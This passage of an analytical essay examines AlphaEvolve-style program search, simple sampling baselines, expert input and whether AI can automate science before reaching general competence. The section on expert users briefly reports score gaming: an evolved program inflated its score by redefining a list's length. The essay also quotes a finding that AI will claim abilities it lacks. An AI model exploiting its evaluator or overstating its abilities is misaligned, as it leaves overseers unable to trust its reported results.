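- Without prompt evolution, the model no longer wrote instructions for its own later prompts. AlphaEvolve normally keeps these in a second database and evolves them alongside the programs.
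- Without whole-file evolution, the model could change only the function that measures a scheme's error.
- With a small model only, AlphaEvolve lost the occasional suggestions of a stronger one.

The white paper tests all five changes on matrix multiplication and the first two on kissing arrangements, running each version three times. Every change made the results significantly worse. The paper plots the results as curves of a combined score, so it is unclear how many multiplications each part saved or how many spheres it added.

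Without evolution, AlphaEvolve amounts to asking a model the same question many times and keeping the best answer. This method is much simpler than a search loop, so it would be useful to know how well it works on other problems.

### Asking many times and keeping the best

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested two simple methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. The first, independent sampling, uses the model to generate up to 2,000 programs and keeps the best. The second, sampling in rounds, generates 20 programs at a time. From the second round on, each prompt includes three programs from the previous round and the bounds they reached. The method picks these three at random from the programs that ran without crashing, regardless of score. After ten rounds, it starts again from scratch.

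AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so the main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source program. Each method had $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ended before AlphaEvolve's results came out. The arrows show whether a higher or lower number is better.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sampling in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
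| Packing 26 circles ↑ | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions ↑ | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance ↓ | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap ↓ | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
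| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |

Although sampling in rounds never selects programs by their scores, it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and AlphaEvolve on four. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and AlphaEvolve on two.

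The kissing problem is the main exception. Both simple methods stopped at 438 spheres, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. Gideoni and colleagues note that models often start by writing out an arrangement directly instead of extending a known one, so they expected repeated improvement to help here. But ShinkaEvolve, which improves programs repeatedly, reached only 402, so a search loop alone doesn't explain AlphaEvolve's result. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. In search mode, its programs also start from the best arrangement found so far, while each program in this test had five minutes to produce an answer.

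The simple methods also did well in other fields. On ten competitive programming problems, with 50 programs per method, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sampling in rounds beat AIDE, a program designed for such competitions, on six, while independent sampling beat it on only two. Almost every first attempt at these competitions crashed, so Gideoni and colleagues had to add a step in which the model reads the error message and repairs its program.

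A third test was to design a procedure for answering competition mathematics questions with a small model. Every automated method, including independent sampling, at first did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. The searches had picked procedures that scored well by chance on a small set of questions. Retesting the leading candidates on more questions produced a procedure about as good as taking the most common answer.

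The exact number of wins deserves little weight, because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) shows that the number of runs can change which search program does better. The Heilbronn problem asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle between them is as large as possible. On one version of it, the search program AdaEvolve is expected to beat another, EvoX, if each has one run, but EvoX does better when each has 40.

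### Where a better loop still helps

Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, found more benefit from an elaborate loop. Their open-source system, CodeEvolve, beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on four of nine problems and matched one. The gains were small, including the one on the 26-circle problem, where CodeEvolve reached a total radius of 2.63598. On the second autocorrelation inequality, it scored 0.881, well below AlphaEvolve's later 0.961.

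They also compared the full system with a simpler evolutionary loop and with repeated prompting that didn't build on earlier attempts. For packing 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve. For 26 circles, the simpler loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to catch up. These tests used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open-weight model for programming.

A good search loop may matter more when the model is weak, which could explain why the two studies differ. With Gemini 2.5, ShinkaEvolve and the two sampling methods ended within about 0.004 of one another on 26 circles. When Assumpção and colleagues ran CodeEvolve and ShinkaEvolve with Qwen, the best CodeEvolve run was about 0.02 ahead. However, the two studies also used different budgets and settings.

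Theorem proving provides a similar comparison with a stronger model. AlphaProof Nexus, the Google DeepMind system that solved nine open Erdős problems, used an evolutionary loop inspired by AlphaEvolve. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system obtained the gradual score that Lean lacks. A cheaper model compared unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system turned its verdicts into ratings like those used in chess. The ratings were an imperfect guide, because on problems the system failed to solve, the highest-rated attempts often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the theorem.

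The team then tried a basic agent on the same nine problems. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro worked separately, each revising its own proof in response to Lean's error messages and leaving notes for its next attempt. They had no shared database, no rating and no help from the specialized prover AlphaProof. The basic agent solved all nine problems but cost more on the harder ones. The comparison favours the full system because it includes only problems that system had already solved, and the basic agent might have solved others. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift from specialized systems "toward simple agentic loops" as language models improve.

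An agent left to run its own search can stop too early. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) reports that coding agents often stopped once small changes no longer helped, even when their instructions encouraged a long search. On a task to speed up a kernel, an outer loop helped mainly by keeping the search going. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, running its own search, got no lower than 1,667 processor cycles, which it reached in the fourth round. AEvo, which puts a coding agent inside an outer loop that keeps the records and decides when to stop, got down to 1,138 within 100 rounds.

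### What changes during a run

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues looked at how programs change between the first attempt and the last. They recorded 121 runs of 100 steps each, covering four open-source search programs, five models, and 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming.

In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the model added were identical to lines it had deleted from an ancestor of the same program. This share grew over time in 118 of the runs. The most common edits changed numerical settings, such as a step size. Edits that changed a program's structure or made it more efficient were less common but more likely to raise the score.

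The team also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and used a standard optimizer to adjust the numbers in them, with only 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the adjusted program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. In one case, it scored 0.886, while the full run ended at 0.521. Much of the later search was therefore adjusting numbers, which a standard optimizer does better and in few tests. The model's main contribution was the structure of the program, which it had often found by the middle of the run.

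These runs were short, whereas an AlphaEvolve run can last several days and generate tens of thousands of programs. In search mode, those programs do much of the numerical adjustment themselves. AlphaEvolve may therefore waste less of the model's computation on adjusting numbers, but nobody outside Google can check this without the code.

The prompt and the model account for much of an improvement, and luck accounts for some of the rest. Pelleriti and colleagues reran the prompts behind 36 improvements ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached about three-quarters of the original score.

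### A general model in a narrow job

FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, while AlphaEvolve got better results from stronger ones. One likely reason is that AlphaEvolve, unlike FunSearch, lets the model rewrite a whole file and gives it background on the problem, so a stronger model can apply more of its knowledge.

Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with a much smaller one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. They tested both on the first autocorrelation inequality, a problem about how low the peak of a function's convolution with itself can be when the function's integral is fixed. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls in 50 runs as the expensive one did in 20. If the calls were of similar length, the cheap model's 50 runs would still have cost 7 to 15 times less than the expensive model's 20. The cheapest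 way to beat the published record was to run the cheap model many times, at a total cost of a few dollars.

AlphaEvolve did not do as well on Nikodym sets, where it never found the most elaborate constructions. The expensive model needs fewer calls, and this advantage tends to grow on harder problems. But adding some calls to cheaper models could work better than using only expensive ones, perhaps because the weaker models suggested different approaches.

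A search that needs fewer model calls can also cost more. CodeEvolve needed about 900 calls to Qwen, costing about $6, to beat AlphaEvolve on 26 circles. With Gemini 2.5 it needed about 400 calls, costing about $35. Longer reasoning can still be worthwhile, though. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) cites a system called Vesper that did better with the same number of tokens by thinking longer about fewer programs.

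AlphaEvolve is narrow if judged as a whole, because it only improves programs that someone else has arranged to score. The Gemini models inside it are broader and can also summarize a report or answer questions about history. DeepMind's earlier AlphaTensor was narrower than AlphaEvolve, because it learned to find matrix multiplication schemes and could not have edited a circuit or written a scheduling rule. AlphaEvolve could do all three without retraining because Gemini's training had already covered a good deal of mathematics, hardware and programming.

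AlphaEvolve is therefore better described as a narrow use of a general model, so its results don't show that a machine can make discoveries without broad knowledge. But that knowledge can fall far short of general competence. The Gemini 2.0 models of 2025 were much less capable than today's models, and for some packing problems even a small programming model was enough.

### Posing the problem

Gideoni and colleagues found in their tests that changing how a problem was posed could matter much more than changing the search method. Their main example is the uncertainty inequality, which concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Neither may be positive at zero, and each must stop being negative beyond some distance from zero. The product of these two distances can't be arbitrarily small. Any function that meets the conditions puts an upper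 limit on the smallest possible product.

AlphaEvolve searched only among functions of the form

f(x) = (a₀H₀ + a₁H₄ + a₂H₈ + a₃H₁₂) e^(−πx²),

where H₀, H₄, H₈ and H₁₂ are standard polynomials, evaluated at √(2π)x. This form came from an earlier paper by mathematicians. It is convenient because such a function is its own Fourier transform, so the two distances are equal. The earlier paper had reached 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods all reached 0.3521.

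Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms instead of four and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical problems. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached 0.3482. Changing the formula improved the result about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve originally had. The extra search had presumably reached the limit of the four-term form, and a search program can't go beyond the form its evaluator accepts.

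Restricting a problem has the opposite effect. When the team limited the step functions for Erdős's problem to ten steps, all three methods stopped at 0.3824, well short of the best known bound, and more search would probably not have helped.

Hints in the prompt can also change the result. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing circles gives the best known total, recommends particular optimization routines, and suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges. ShinkaEvolve reached its best result in all three runs with these hints, and in one of three without them. But the same hints made both sampling methods slightly worse. Whether a hint helps seems to depend on the system as well as the problem, and comparing two systems with different prompts may mostly measure the effect of the prompts.

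### What experts add

Most of the open problems in the 2025 white paper came from two mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised on how to present them to AlphaEvolve. In their later study with Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner, AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. They found that it tends to keep the gist of the advice it receives and make the most of it. They did not compare experts with others in a controlled experiment, but one of their tests shows that very little advice can be enough.

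In the test, AlphaEvolve searched for Nikodym sets that were as small as possible on a two-dimensional grid of q² points, where q is the square of a prime. Without hints, it found only sets that left out some multiple of q log q points. The team then ran it again and told it that a set of about q² − q^(3/2) points was possible, which mathematicians already knew. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually found several that left out nearly q^(3/2).

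For q = 101², or 10,201, the grid has about 104 million points, and q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million. That is about 11 times q log q, which is about 94,000.

The hint contained a target but no method. It may have led the model to recall a published construction, or it may have kept the search from settling for the wrong kind of set. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, AlphaEvolve was capable of a much better answer than the one it first found. For an open problem, nobody knows whether a target is achievable, but an expert can make a good guess and ask the system to aim for it.

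AlphaEvolve could also use more detailed advice. Given hints from a paper with a complicated construction, it reproduced the construction as code after a few hundred attempts and slightly improved it for small primes. Sometimes less information worked better. When the team wanted a general method, they showed AlphaEvolve its best answers for small cases only, which encouraged simpler ideas that also worked for larger cases.

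*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes how eleven mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe used AlphaEvolve for three months on problems of their choice. They ran more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each. A typical user started with short runs, changed the goal or the scoring after seeing what went wrong, and only later started runs lasting several days. The mathematicians kept redirecting AlphaEvolve between runs, though it worked alone during each one.

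One participant wanted to slice a set of edges with as few flat cuts as possible. Counting the cuts did not guide the search once it had found the easy answer. The participant suggested giving credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that slicing 99% of them was a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed a large penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete answers while complete ones still scored higher. Choosing this score took knowledge of both the mathematics and AlphaEvolve.

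Participants also spent much of their effort closing loopholes. One program raised its score by creating a new type of list and redefining its length. In other cases, users had to work out whether a higher score came from a new idea or a lucky configuration.

Software is taking over some of the expert's work. AlphaEvolve's interface includes an assistant that turns a short description into a starting program and an evaluator, and a second agent that looks for known loopholes. Several participants said they would not have tried their ideas if they had needed to write the code. Much of the assistant's advice came from Google's own experts, who had spent months learning how to present problems to AlphaEvolve. For example, they had found that AlphaEvolve does better on a kissing problem when asked for a timed search that improves an existing arrangement than when asked for a complete arrangement.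 Writing this knowledge into the assistant's instructions makes it available to every user. The 11 mathematicians also had direct help from the AlphaEvolve team, so the study does not show how well they would have managed with the software alone.

### The cases side by side

People chose the problem in every case below, and in all but the last they also supplied a program to score the answers. The third column lists their other main contributions. Later work has improved on four of AlphaEvolve's seven mathematical results in the table.

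| Case | What was scored | What else people supplied | Does it still stand as the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 matrix multiplication | Number of multiplications, and how often runs reached the lowest | A standard search program and a request for near-whole numbers | Yes, at 48, but Kaporin got there first |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | Bound reached in about five hours | The theory, a four-level formulation and a working optimizer | No, beaten twice in October 2026 |
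| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Number of spheres | Advice on framing it as a timed search | No, 593 has risen to 604 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Bound proved by a step function | The theorem that makes step functions count as proof | No, the bound is now 0.380862 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Distance beyond which the function is never negative | A formula with four terms | No, eight terms gave 0.3482 |
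| Kakeya sets in three dimensions | Average size over many primes | Passing the work to two other AI systems | Not known to have been beaten |
| Hardness of the travelling salesman problem | Strength of the gadget | The proof that turns a gadget into a theorem | Not known to have been beaten |
| Google's job scheduling | Performance in a simulator | The simulator and the existing rule | No public record exists |
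| Gemini's training kernel | Running time on real chips | The kernel and the existing rule | No public record exists |
| COVID-19 forecasts (ERA) | Error against actual admissions | Hospital data and published methods | Best average over the season on the CDC's leaderboard |
| Riemann hypothesis (Claude) | Nothing until Lean checked the proof | Alpöge's initial ideas and months of guidance | Yes, the hypothesis is proved |

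## Whether the cases show that science can be automated before general competence

The strong claim depends on an argument like this:

1. AlphaEvolve and later systems have made real discoveries.
2. Those systems lack general competence.
3. Their method works on enough of science to count as automating it.
4. So AI can automate science before it reaches general competence.

Most of the disagreement is about how much of science the method can be applied to. What we count as a discovery and how narrow these systems were also matter.

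### Whether the discoveries are real

When AlphaEvolve came out in May 2025, Huan Sun of Ohio State University advised taking the results "with a grain of salt" until outsiders had tested the system, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. Outsiders have since verified the main mathematical results and had success with open-source versions of the method. AlphaEvolve's results still count as discoveries even though Igor Kaporin had reached 48 multiplications first and later searches soon beat several of the other records, because human scientists often duplicate and overtake one another's discoveries too.

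De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that definition, the 17 million lines of code behind the Riemann hypothesis result are not yet a proof. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

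The objection applies to some cases more than others. Anthropic's solution to the invariant subspace problem is five pages long, and mathematicians can read it. Terence Tao used AlphaEvolve's construction for Nikodym sets as the starting point for a better one. Even from an unreadable proof, mathematicians learn that the theorem is true.

Still, De Toffoli and Duede are right that understanding is part of what people want from mathematics. In a lecture in summer 2026, Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for what he called proof digestion, which includes explaining results and finding better proofs of them. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, compares mathematicians to astronomers who used to be their own telescopes. If AI is now the telescope, it has made real discoveries possible, but someone still has to do the astronomer's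 job. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that AI has automated science than against the claim that it has made discoveries.

### How narrow the systems were

AlphaEvolve lacks general competence, since it can't start until someone gives it a problem and an evaluator. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a much higher standard, defining general intelligence as having all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. As a test, he suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

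But the language model inside AlphaEvolve has very broad training. Mario Krenn, who leads the Artificial Scientist Lab at a Max Planck institute in Germany, told Scientific American that he thought AlphaEvolve was the first successful demonstration of new discoveries based on general-purpose language models. Most earlier successes, including the protein-structure system AlphaFold, had used a learning algorithm designed for one task. So Krenn was impressed by how general AlphaEvolve was. It had also outperformed AlphaTensor, a specialized system.

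Davis thought that calling AlphaEvolve general-purpose was "the exact opposite of the truth", because it accepts such a narrow range of problems. The AlphaEvolve team says in a May 2026 progress report that the system is becoming general-purpose. Both are partly right, because AlphaEvolve applies a general model to a narrow range of problems.

AlphaFold is a better example of discovery without general ability. It models only molecular structure, yet it predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins. Hassabis says it was trained on roughly 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over 30 to 40 years. In principle, people could automate much of science with many narrow systems like this, but they would need to build a separate one for each task, and few tasks have decades of suitable data.

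The word "before" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. The cases support the claim that automated discovery came earlier than general competence, because AI made discoveries while it was still bad at much ordinary intellectual work. They don't support the stronger claim that discovery doesn't depend on broad ability, since AlphaEvolve improved when it had a stronger model, and general-purpose models made most of the famous discoveries of 2026. Automating more of science may require more generality, in which case a system that could do all of science might also be generally competent.

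A defender of the strong claim can reply that if AI automates most of science years before it can do most other work, it matters little whether it needed broad training first. That's a fair reply, but it assumes the method can be extended to most of science.

### Verifier's law

Jason Wei takes the most optimistic view of the method's reach. His *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, published in July 2025, two months after AlphaEvolve's release, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets his five conditions for verifiability. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size.

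Wei gives two reasons. Neural networks learn fastest when they get many clear signals quickly, and AI has already solved most benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to verify. The benchmark record is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Wei notes, a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so there are few of them on which AI could have succeeded or failed.

He also points out that overfitting, when a program does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones, is normally a serious fault but doesn't matter if we only want the answer to one valuable problem. This applies to packing spheres, but not to the zebrafish program that predicted familiar recordings with the wrong circuit, because there the researchers wanted the mechanism and the score measured only the predictions.

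One of Wei's conditions is that the score measures degrees of success, but AI proved the Riemann hypothesis without such a score. So a task may not need one if the model is good enough at judging its own progress.

The limited claim depends on something like the assumption that AI will fail where verification is hard, which verifier's law does not imply. The evidence for this assumption is mixed, since models were poor at choosing between research proposals but good at designing political science studies.

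### How much of science has a cheap score

Nobody has measured what share of scientific work a program could score. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published two months before AlphaEvolve in March 2025, gives a rough count of the tasks in medical science that require only abstract reasoning. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett took 14 tasks from an occupational survey and guessed that six met this description, including only one of the five most important. The other four were handling toxic materials safely, evaluating the effects of drugs and microorganisms, planning and directing studies, and analysing tissue samples.

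A program can probably score fewer than six of the 14 tasks quickly. The six tasks include teaching, writing articles, applying for grants and advising health officials. A language model can draft a grant application, but no program can quickly tell whether the proposed study is a good one. But a program can score parts of some tasks that Erdil and Barnett excluded, such as finding cells in an image of a tissue sample. The count also doesn't reflect how long each task takes.

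Computer systems research should be one of the fields best suited to automation, because researchers can test many of their ideas in simulators. Even there, the doctoral students in the Berkeley survey spent only about 40% of their research time designing and evaluating solutions.

Simon Frieder, a mathematician and AI researcher at Oxford, predicted in May 2025 that people would probably use AlphaEvolve only for the "narrow slice" of tasks that they can present as problems to solve through code. That still describes well how the system works, but these tasks have turned out to include DNA sequencing, quantum circuits and, with a similar system, hospital forecasts, which is a wider range than Frieder's phrase suggests.

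Automatic checking of mathematics cannot fully test a theory in physics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results that AI helped to produce within ten days in November, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a "candidate framework" for a quantum theory of gravity. The proof settled its question as soon as the checkers accepted it. A theory of gravity also has to match nature, so it remains a candidate even if all the mathematics is right.

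The pseudonymous neuroscientist Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, expects physics to benefit quickly because getting the mathematics right is such a large part of it. Neuroskeptic is less hopeful about biology, where a missing proof almost never holds up research. Biologists can never be as sure of their data as mathematicians can be when they build on a lemma that Lean has accepted.

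### Turning more of science into scored problems

The share isn't fixed, because people can create new scores. Hassabis looks for problems with three features: a huge number of possible answers, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to maximize or minimize. He says many problems fit. Krenn similarly expected AlphaEvolve's approach to work wherever a good solution can be concretely measured or simulated, and suggested using it to design microscopes, telescopes and materials.

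Hassabis's most ambitious example is a virtual cell. He would first simulate a single chain of reactions, then a simple organism such as yeast. If the simulation were realistic enough, biologists could run experiments in it, perhaps orders of magnitude faster than in a laboratory, and use the laboratory only to confirm the results.

An accurate simulator has to contain much of the biology that people want to discover with it. AlphaFold partly avoids this problem, because it learned to predict protein structures from data without anyone working out all the rules of folding. But a learned model is most reliable on cases similar to its training data. A virtual cell could fail on a new kind of drug, as the zebrafish program failed on a new pattern of stripes.

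Automated laboratories would let AI test ideas in the real world. Suppose a search needs 1,000 tests of possible materials and each takes a day. One robot would take almost three years. A hundred robots could do it in ten days, but only if the tests didn't depend on one another. If the search needs 20 rounds, each building on the results of the last, it takes at least 20 days however many robots there are. That's still fast, but if each test takes five years, as a test of a diet's effects might, 20 rounds take a century.

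So automated laboratories would help most in fields like materials science, where experiments are short but laborious. They can't do much to speed up studies that have to wait for people to fall ill.

### Who asks the question

A more basic objection to the hope of scoring everything is that posing the problem and working out how to score answers are often much of the science. A program can score answers to Erdős's overlap problem only because a person had proved a theorem that makes this possible. On the uncertainty inequality, a better formula helped far more than further search.

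Wei describes this kind of preparation as front-loading. If someone has already written the answer key to a competition problem or a good set of tests for a program, checking each new answer is trivial. The best reply to the objection is that people only have to do this work once. Biologists spent decades determining protein structures, but AlphaFold then used those structures to predict more than a thousand times as many. Software has also started to write evaluators, though experts still have to notice when those evaluators reward the wrong thing.

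Hassabis calls asking the right question "the hardest part of science". At a World Economic Forum session in January 2026, he said that coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because people can verify the output, whereas a chemist may have to test a new compound experimentally. He added that coming up with a question or theory is much harder than solving an existing problem. Fortune (2026) reports that he would expect AI to produce its own breakthrough conjectures before he considered it equal to human intelligence. He expects hypotheses to come from human experts for the next decade or so.

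Häggström (2026) criticizes this kind of argument in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*. Within a week of the Riemann proof, a colleague told him that AI can't be truly creative because no AI has come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis, which Häggström calls moving the goalposts.

That may be fair to the colleague, but Hassabis had set the same standard months before the proof, using the Riemann hypothesis as his example. A better criticism is that the standard is too high. Hardly any human scientists ever ask a question that good, yet most do useful work. Mathematics also has many open problems that people already consider important, so AI could make progress for a long time without posing new ones.

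Other sciences also have famous questions, but these are rarely stated in a testable form. To investigate what causes Alzheimer's disease, for example, a researcher has to turn the question into a hypothesis that an affordable experiment could refute. Since that step is part of everyday research, a system that can't do it has not automated the field.

### What a partial speed-up is worth

Suppose a program can score 30% of the work in some field, and AI makes this part 100 times faster. In a project that used to take 100 weeks, the 30 weeks of scored work shrink to 0.3, but the other 70 weeks remain. The project now takes 70.3 weeks, so research as a whole is only about 1.4 times faster. Making the scored part infinitely fast would save only another 0.3 weeks.

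The 30% is only an illustration. With the 40% from the Berkeley survey, the speed-up would be about 1.7.

Computer scientists know this calculation as Amdahl's law. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a more general version, in which research institutions can move their money to wherever it is most useful. If AI becomes λ times as productive at tasks that make up a share s of spending, and bottlenecks are as strong as Jones thinks is typical, research speeds up by a factor of

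1 / (1 − s(1 − 1/√λ))².

With s = 0.3 and λ = 100, that is 1/0.73², or about 1.9.

The result is higher than 1.4 because people can move to the slow part. Suppose a laboratory has 30 people who spend three weeks on the scored stage of a project, and 70 others who then spend seven weeks on the rest. If AI cuts the first stage to almost nothing, the total falls from ten weeks to about seven. But the first stage no longer needs 30 people. If 26 of them move to the second stage, the first takes about 0.2 weeks and the second 5.1, for a total of 5.3. This assumes that the 26 can do the other work and that extra people make it faster. The second assumption fails for a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

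In Jones's model, how many kinds of work AI can do matters much more than how well it does them. The table shows the greatest possible speed-up if machines become infinitely productive at everything they do, assuming they start with a third of research spending.

| Share of researchers' current tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
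| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Real speed-ups would be lower, because better AI does not make telescopes and particle accelerators infinitely productive. Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest gains in drug development and particle physics.

Some historical evidence supports strong bottlenecks. Jones points out that a computer can do a calculation in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but our understanding of economics has not improved at anything like that rate. AlphaFold greatly improved protein structure prediction, but on its own it has not made drug development much faster.

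The calculation would underestimate the speedup if better answers in the scored part reduced the slow work. Much of the 70 weeks might go into testing ideas that turn out to be wrong. If AI supplied better candidates and halved that time, the project would take 35.3 weeks, and research would be 2.8 times faster.

Researchers might also move towards questions that a program can score. If the scored share rose from 30% to 60%, the speed-up would be about 2.5, but some of that gain would come from studying different questions. Researchers who gave up on their field's hardest questions because nobody could score them would publish more results and might still learn less of what people wanted to know.

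The slow work of understanding results can also grow. Mathematicians still have to work out what is in the Riemann proof, and the faster AI produces verified results, the more of them people will have to interpret, unless AI also learns to explain them.

### What the two claims imply for forecasts

Forecasters often ask when AI will become transformative. Jones quotes Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky also gave a version specific to research, in which AI can do all the scientific work needed to develop the technology that drives such a change, without help from human scientists.

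This makes automated science the milestone and leaves open whether one general system or many narrower ones would reach it. If the strong claim is right, AI could reach it while still unable to do many ordinary jobs. Forecasters should then watch discoveries most closely, because there might be little warning in the labour market. However, Karnofsky's version requires AI to perform all the necessary functions of scientists, including those AlphaEvolve leaves to its users, so AlphaEvolve's results are weak evidence that the milestone is near.

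Erdil and Barnett reject the idea that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else". They argue that doing all of a researcher's job takes physical skill, coordination with other people and the ability to manage long projects. They expect AI to have automated a large share of ordinary work by the time it has these abilities. The public would therefore see several disruptive waves of automation before any great acceleration in science.

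They wrote this before AlphaEvolve and well before the proofs of 2026. Mathematics is now an exception to their sequence, since its breakthroughs came without AI first taking over most other jobs. But the exception is consistent with their argument, because mathematicians need so few of the other abilities on the list.

Epoch AI also estimates that research and development accounts for only about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in US labour productivity since 1988. If that contribution rose in proportion to the speed of research, making research 1.4 times faster would add less than 0.2 points to annual growth. Making it ten times faster, which Jones counts as transformative, would add 3.6 points.

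Jones is more optimistic about small accelerations. He calculates that if annual growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6%, or about 1.4 times as fast, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times at 1.8%. His figures differ from Epoch AI's because he assumes that all of this growth speeds up, while Erdil and Barnett attribute most growth to other things, such as investment and better management. So two forecasters can agree on how much faster research will get but disagree about whether it will transform the economy.

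Transformative AI could still be near even if only the limited claim is true, because parts of AI research are easy to score and progress in the field could produce the general competence that other sciences require. At the World Economic Forum session, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models good at coding and AI research could help build the next generation of models, which would speed up the work further. He found it hard to see this taking longer than a few years, though he acknowledged that AI can't speed up some parts of the loop, such as making chips and training models.

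Erdil and Barnett think those parts could stop the loop early. They calculate that if researchers' ideas and computing power can replace each other only as easily as labour and capital do in US manufacturing, AI improving its own software would stall before it became ten times as efficient. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of how easily the two can be substituted in AI research itself. When Epoch AI tested in October 2026 whether AI could automate AI research, it concluded, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

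If the loop does work, AI could first automate the parts of science that are easy to score, including much of AI research. That would lead to general competence, and AI would automate the laboratory sciences afterwards. This order differs from both the strong claim and what Erdil and Barnett suggest.

Jones proposes measuring progress by breaking real research projects into small tasks and counting how many AI can do reliably and more cheaply than people. One benchmark, PaperBench, has already divided the work of replicating 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 tasks, of which the best AI system in 2025 could do 21%. Forecasters would learn more from a similar count for drug development or neuroscience than from another mathematical record. That count would also have to include choosing the research question, which isn't part of replicating a finished paper.
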